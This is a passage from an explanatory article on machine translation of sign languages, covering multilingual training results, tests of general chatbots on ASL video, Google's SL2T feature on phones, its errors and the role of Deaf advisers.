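| Swiss German | 26.2 | 27.9 | 37.7 |
| Swiss French | 7.2 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
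| Swiss Italian | 22.8 | 20.8 | 25.2 |

Scores in different written languages aren't comparable, as the first column shows: a model with no earlier training on signing got 7.2 in French and 22.8 in Italian. Within each row, training on everything improved the score, with larger gains for the Swiss languages than for ASL. The translations were still poor. For a signed sentence meaning "She is allergic to bee stings", the model wrote the Italian for "She has a better bee."

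The gains were larger with more hours and a different text model. Zhang and colleagues pretrained one version on about 2,800 hours of ASL and another on all 6,600 hours, then fine-tuned both on the same Swiss collections. The score rose from 24.2 to 42.1 for Swiss Italian and from 15.4 to 31.2 for Swiss French. The fine-tuning collections had only 1,901 Swiss Italian sentences and 5,560 Swiss French ones. In the group's best zero-shot setup, adding the other languages raised the score on ASL by 11 points.

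Written text could replace some of the missing video. The same group started with the version that used only American Sign Language (ASL) video and added text translation between English and 11 other languages. They also machine-translated the English captions into those languages, so each ASL clip had several target sentences. The average score after fine-tuning, across six tests in five sign languages, rose from 31.1 to 40.9. Adding 3,800 hours of other sign languages instead had raised it to 40.3. This is encouraging for small sign languages, because text in the surrounding spoken language is often plentiful even where signing video is not.

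Google DeepMind reports the same effect for SL2T, which did better than models trained on single languages, but publishes no figures for it. The Logos experiments on single signs had suggested the same. But Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning one model on all the test languages together gave slightly lower average scores than fine-tuning a separate copy for each, so languages can still compete for a model's capacity.

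### General-purpose models

Chatbots that accept video can try to translate signing without special training. Tanzer's 2024 test gave them one frame per second, too low a rate to follow most signs. He had also seen people claim that these models understood ASL after trying examples whose meaning could be guessed from context.

The newest scores are a little better. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two commercial models with a small open model of about a billion parameters that the team trained for the task. The tests used How2Sign and OpenASL, a collection of 288 hours of ASL video from the web.

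| Model | How2Sign, BLEU | How2Sign, BLEURT | OpenASL, BLEU | OpenASL, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 30.9 | 3.8 | 36.5 |
| Small model after training | 15.5 | 50.4 | 20.8 | 61.7 |

GPT-5's scores are within the range that models reached in 2024 with no understanding. Gemini's result on OpenASL is harder to interpret. It is above the 31.1 that OpenASL's makers got from their own system in 2022, but its BLEU score is lower (3.8 against 6.7). Gemini may have recognized a few signs or simply written plausible English. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the table doesn't show what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

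The general models lack the small model's training in attending to the hands and face. Hu's team trained the small model on ordinary video rather than landmarks. Fine-tuning on captions alone taught it to write fluent English but not where to look. Much of its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the picture, was on the background and the signer's clothes. The team added a second loss that penalised attention away from the hands and face. Then they rewarded translations that scored well and steered the model towards the frames where movement peaked. Landmarks solve the same problem by leaving the background and clothes out of the input.

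### SL2T on a phone

SL2T first reached users in August 2026 on Google's Pixel 11 phones. It works in Gboard, the on-screen keyboard, and in Live Transcribe, which turns speech into text for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Users can sign a message or web search in ASL and get written English. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola phones* that some Samsung, Motorola and other Pixel phones got the feature on 1 December.

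The phone extracts the landmarks itself and sends only the coordinates to Google's servers, so it can discard the video at once. Users often hold the phone in one hand and sign with the other, but none of the studio tests measure this. *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026) confirms that the feature accepts one-handed signing. Google DeepMind also worked on supporting left-handed signers, about a tenth of the total, and on stopping the model from producing text when nobody is signing. Its testers found signing faster and more natural than typing in English, but the company gives no numbers for this or for accuracy on phones.

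Google DeepMind published five of SL2T's translations from FLEURS-ASL, with an account of the mistakes:

- In a sentence about a feathered bird of prey, the interpreter spelled out "prey" quickly, and SL2T wrote that the creature "eats grey".
- It left out the claws in the same sentence, which the interpreter had depicted with a handshape and not named with a sign.
- It put a report of a rugby tournament into the present tense, because the isolated clip gave no sign of when the games took place.

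These weaknesses are to be expected from the way sign languages work, and they affect facts as well as style. A misread spelling is harmless in a web search, but in a clinic it could change the name of a drug. Even the Deaf translator misread a number from a studio recording.

Google therefore released the tool for limited use (Glenn, 2026, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*). Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers, would also limit the use of AI. They accept it for transport announcements or recorded information if deaf experts check the quality, but never as a replacement for a qualified interpreter in a medical consultation, a legal interview or an immigration hearing. They also fear that institutions will save money by giving some deaf people interpreters and others an app. A warning from the maker can't prevent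 that, because each institution decides what to offer.

Deaf people had more say in SL2T than in most earlier projects. Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived it, and Deaf partners helped collect data and test the product. Google also set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of Deaf organisations and experts from several countries. The company and the committee wrote a joint impact report on the capabilities and limits of this first release, and Google plans to do the same for later ones. Google DeepMind says the committee influences its development priorities, which is less than the power to stop a release. Deaf researchers had asked to lead the field, but Google still owns the model and the data.

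SL2T translates only from sign language to text. In a conversation through Live Transcribe, the deaf person can sign, but the hearing person's answer comes back as written English, which many signers read as a second language. Google is also working on generating signing. Captioned video of mixed quality is less suitable for that task because it includes signing by learners and hurried interpreters, which a model can learn to understand but shouldn't copy.

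The product also began with only ASL, although three-quarters of its training data is in other sign languages. Google says more languages will follow. Most of them have no independent test like FLEURS-ASL, so their signers will have little besides Google's claims and their own experience to judge the translations by.
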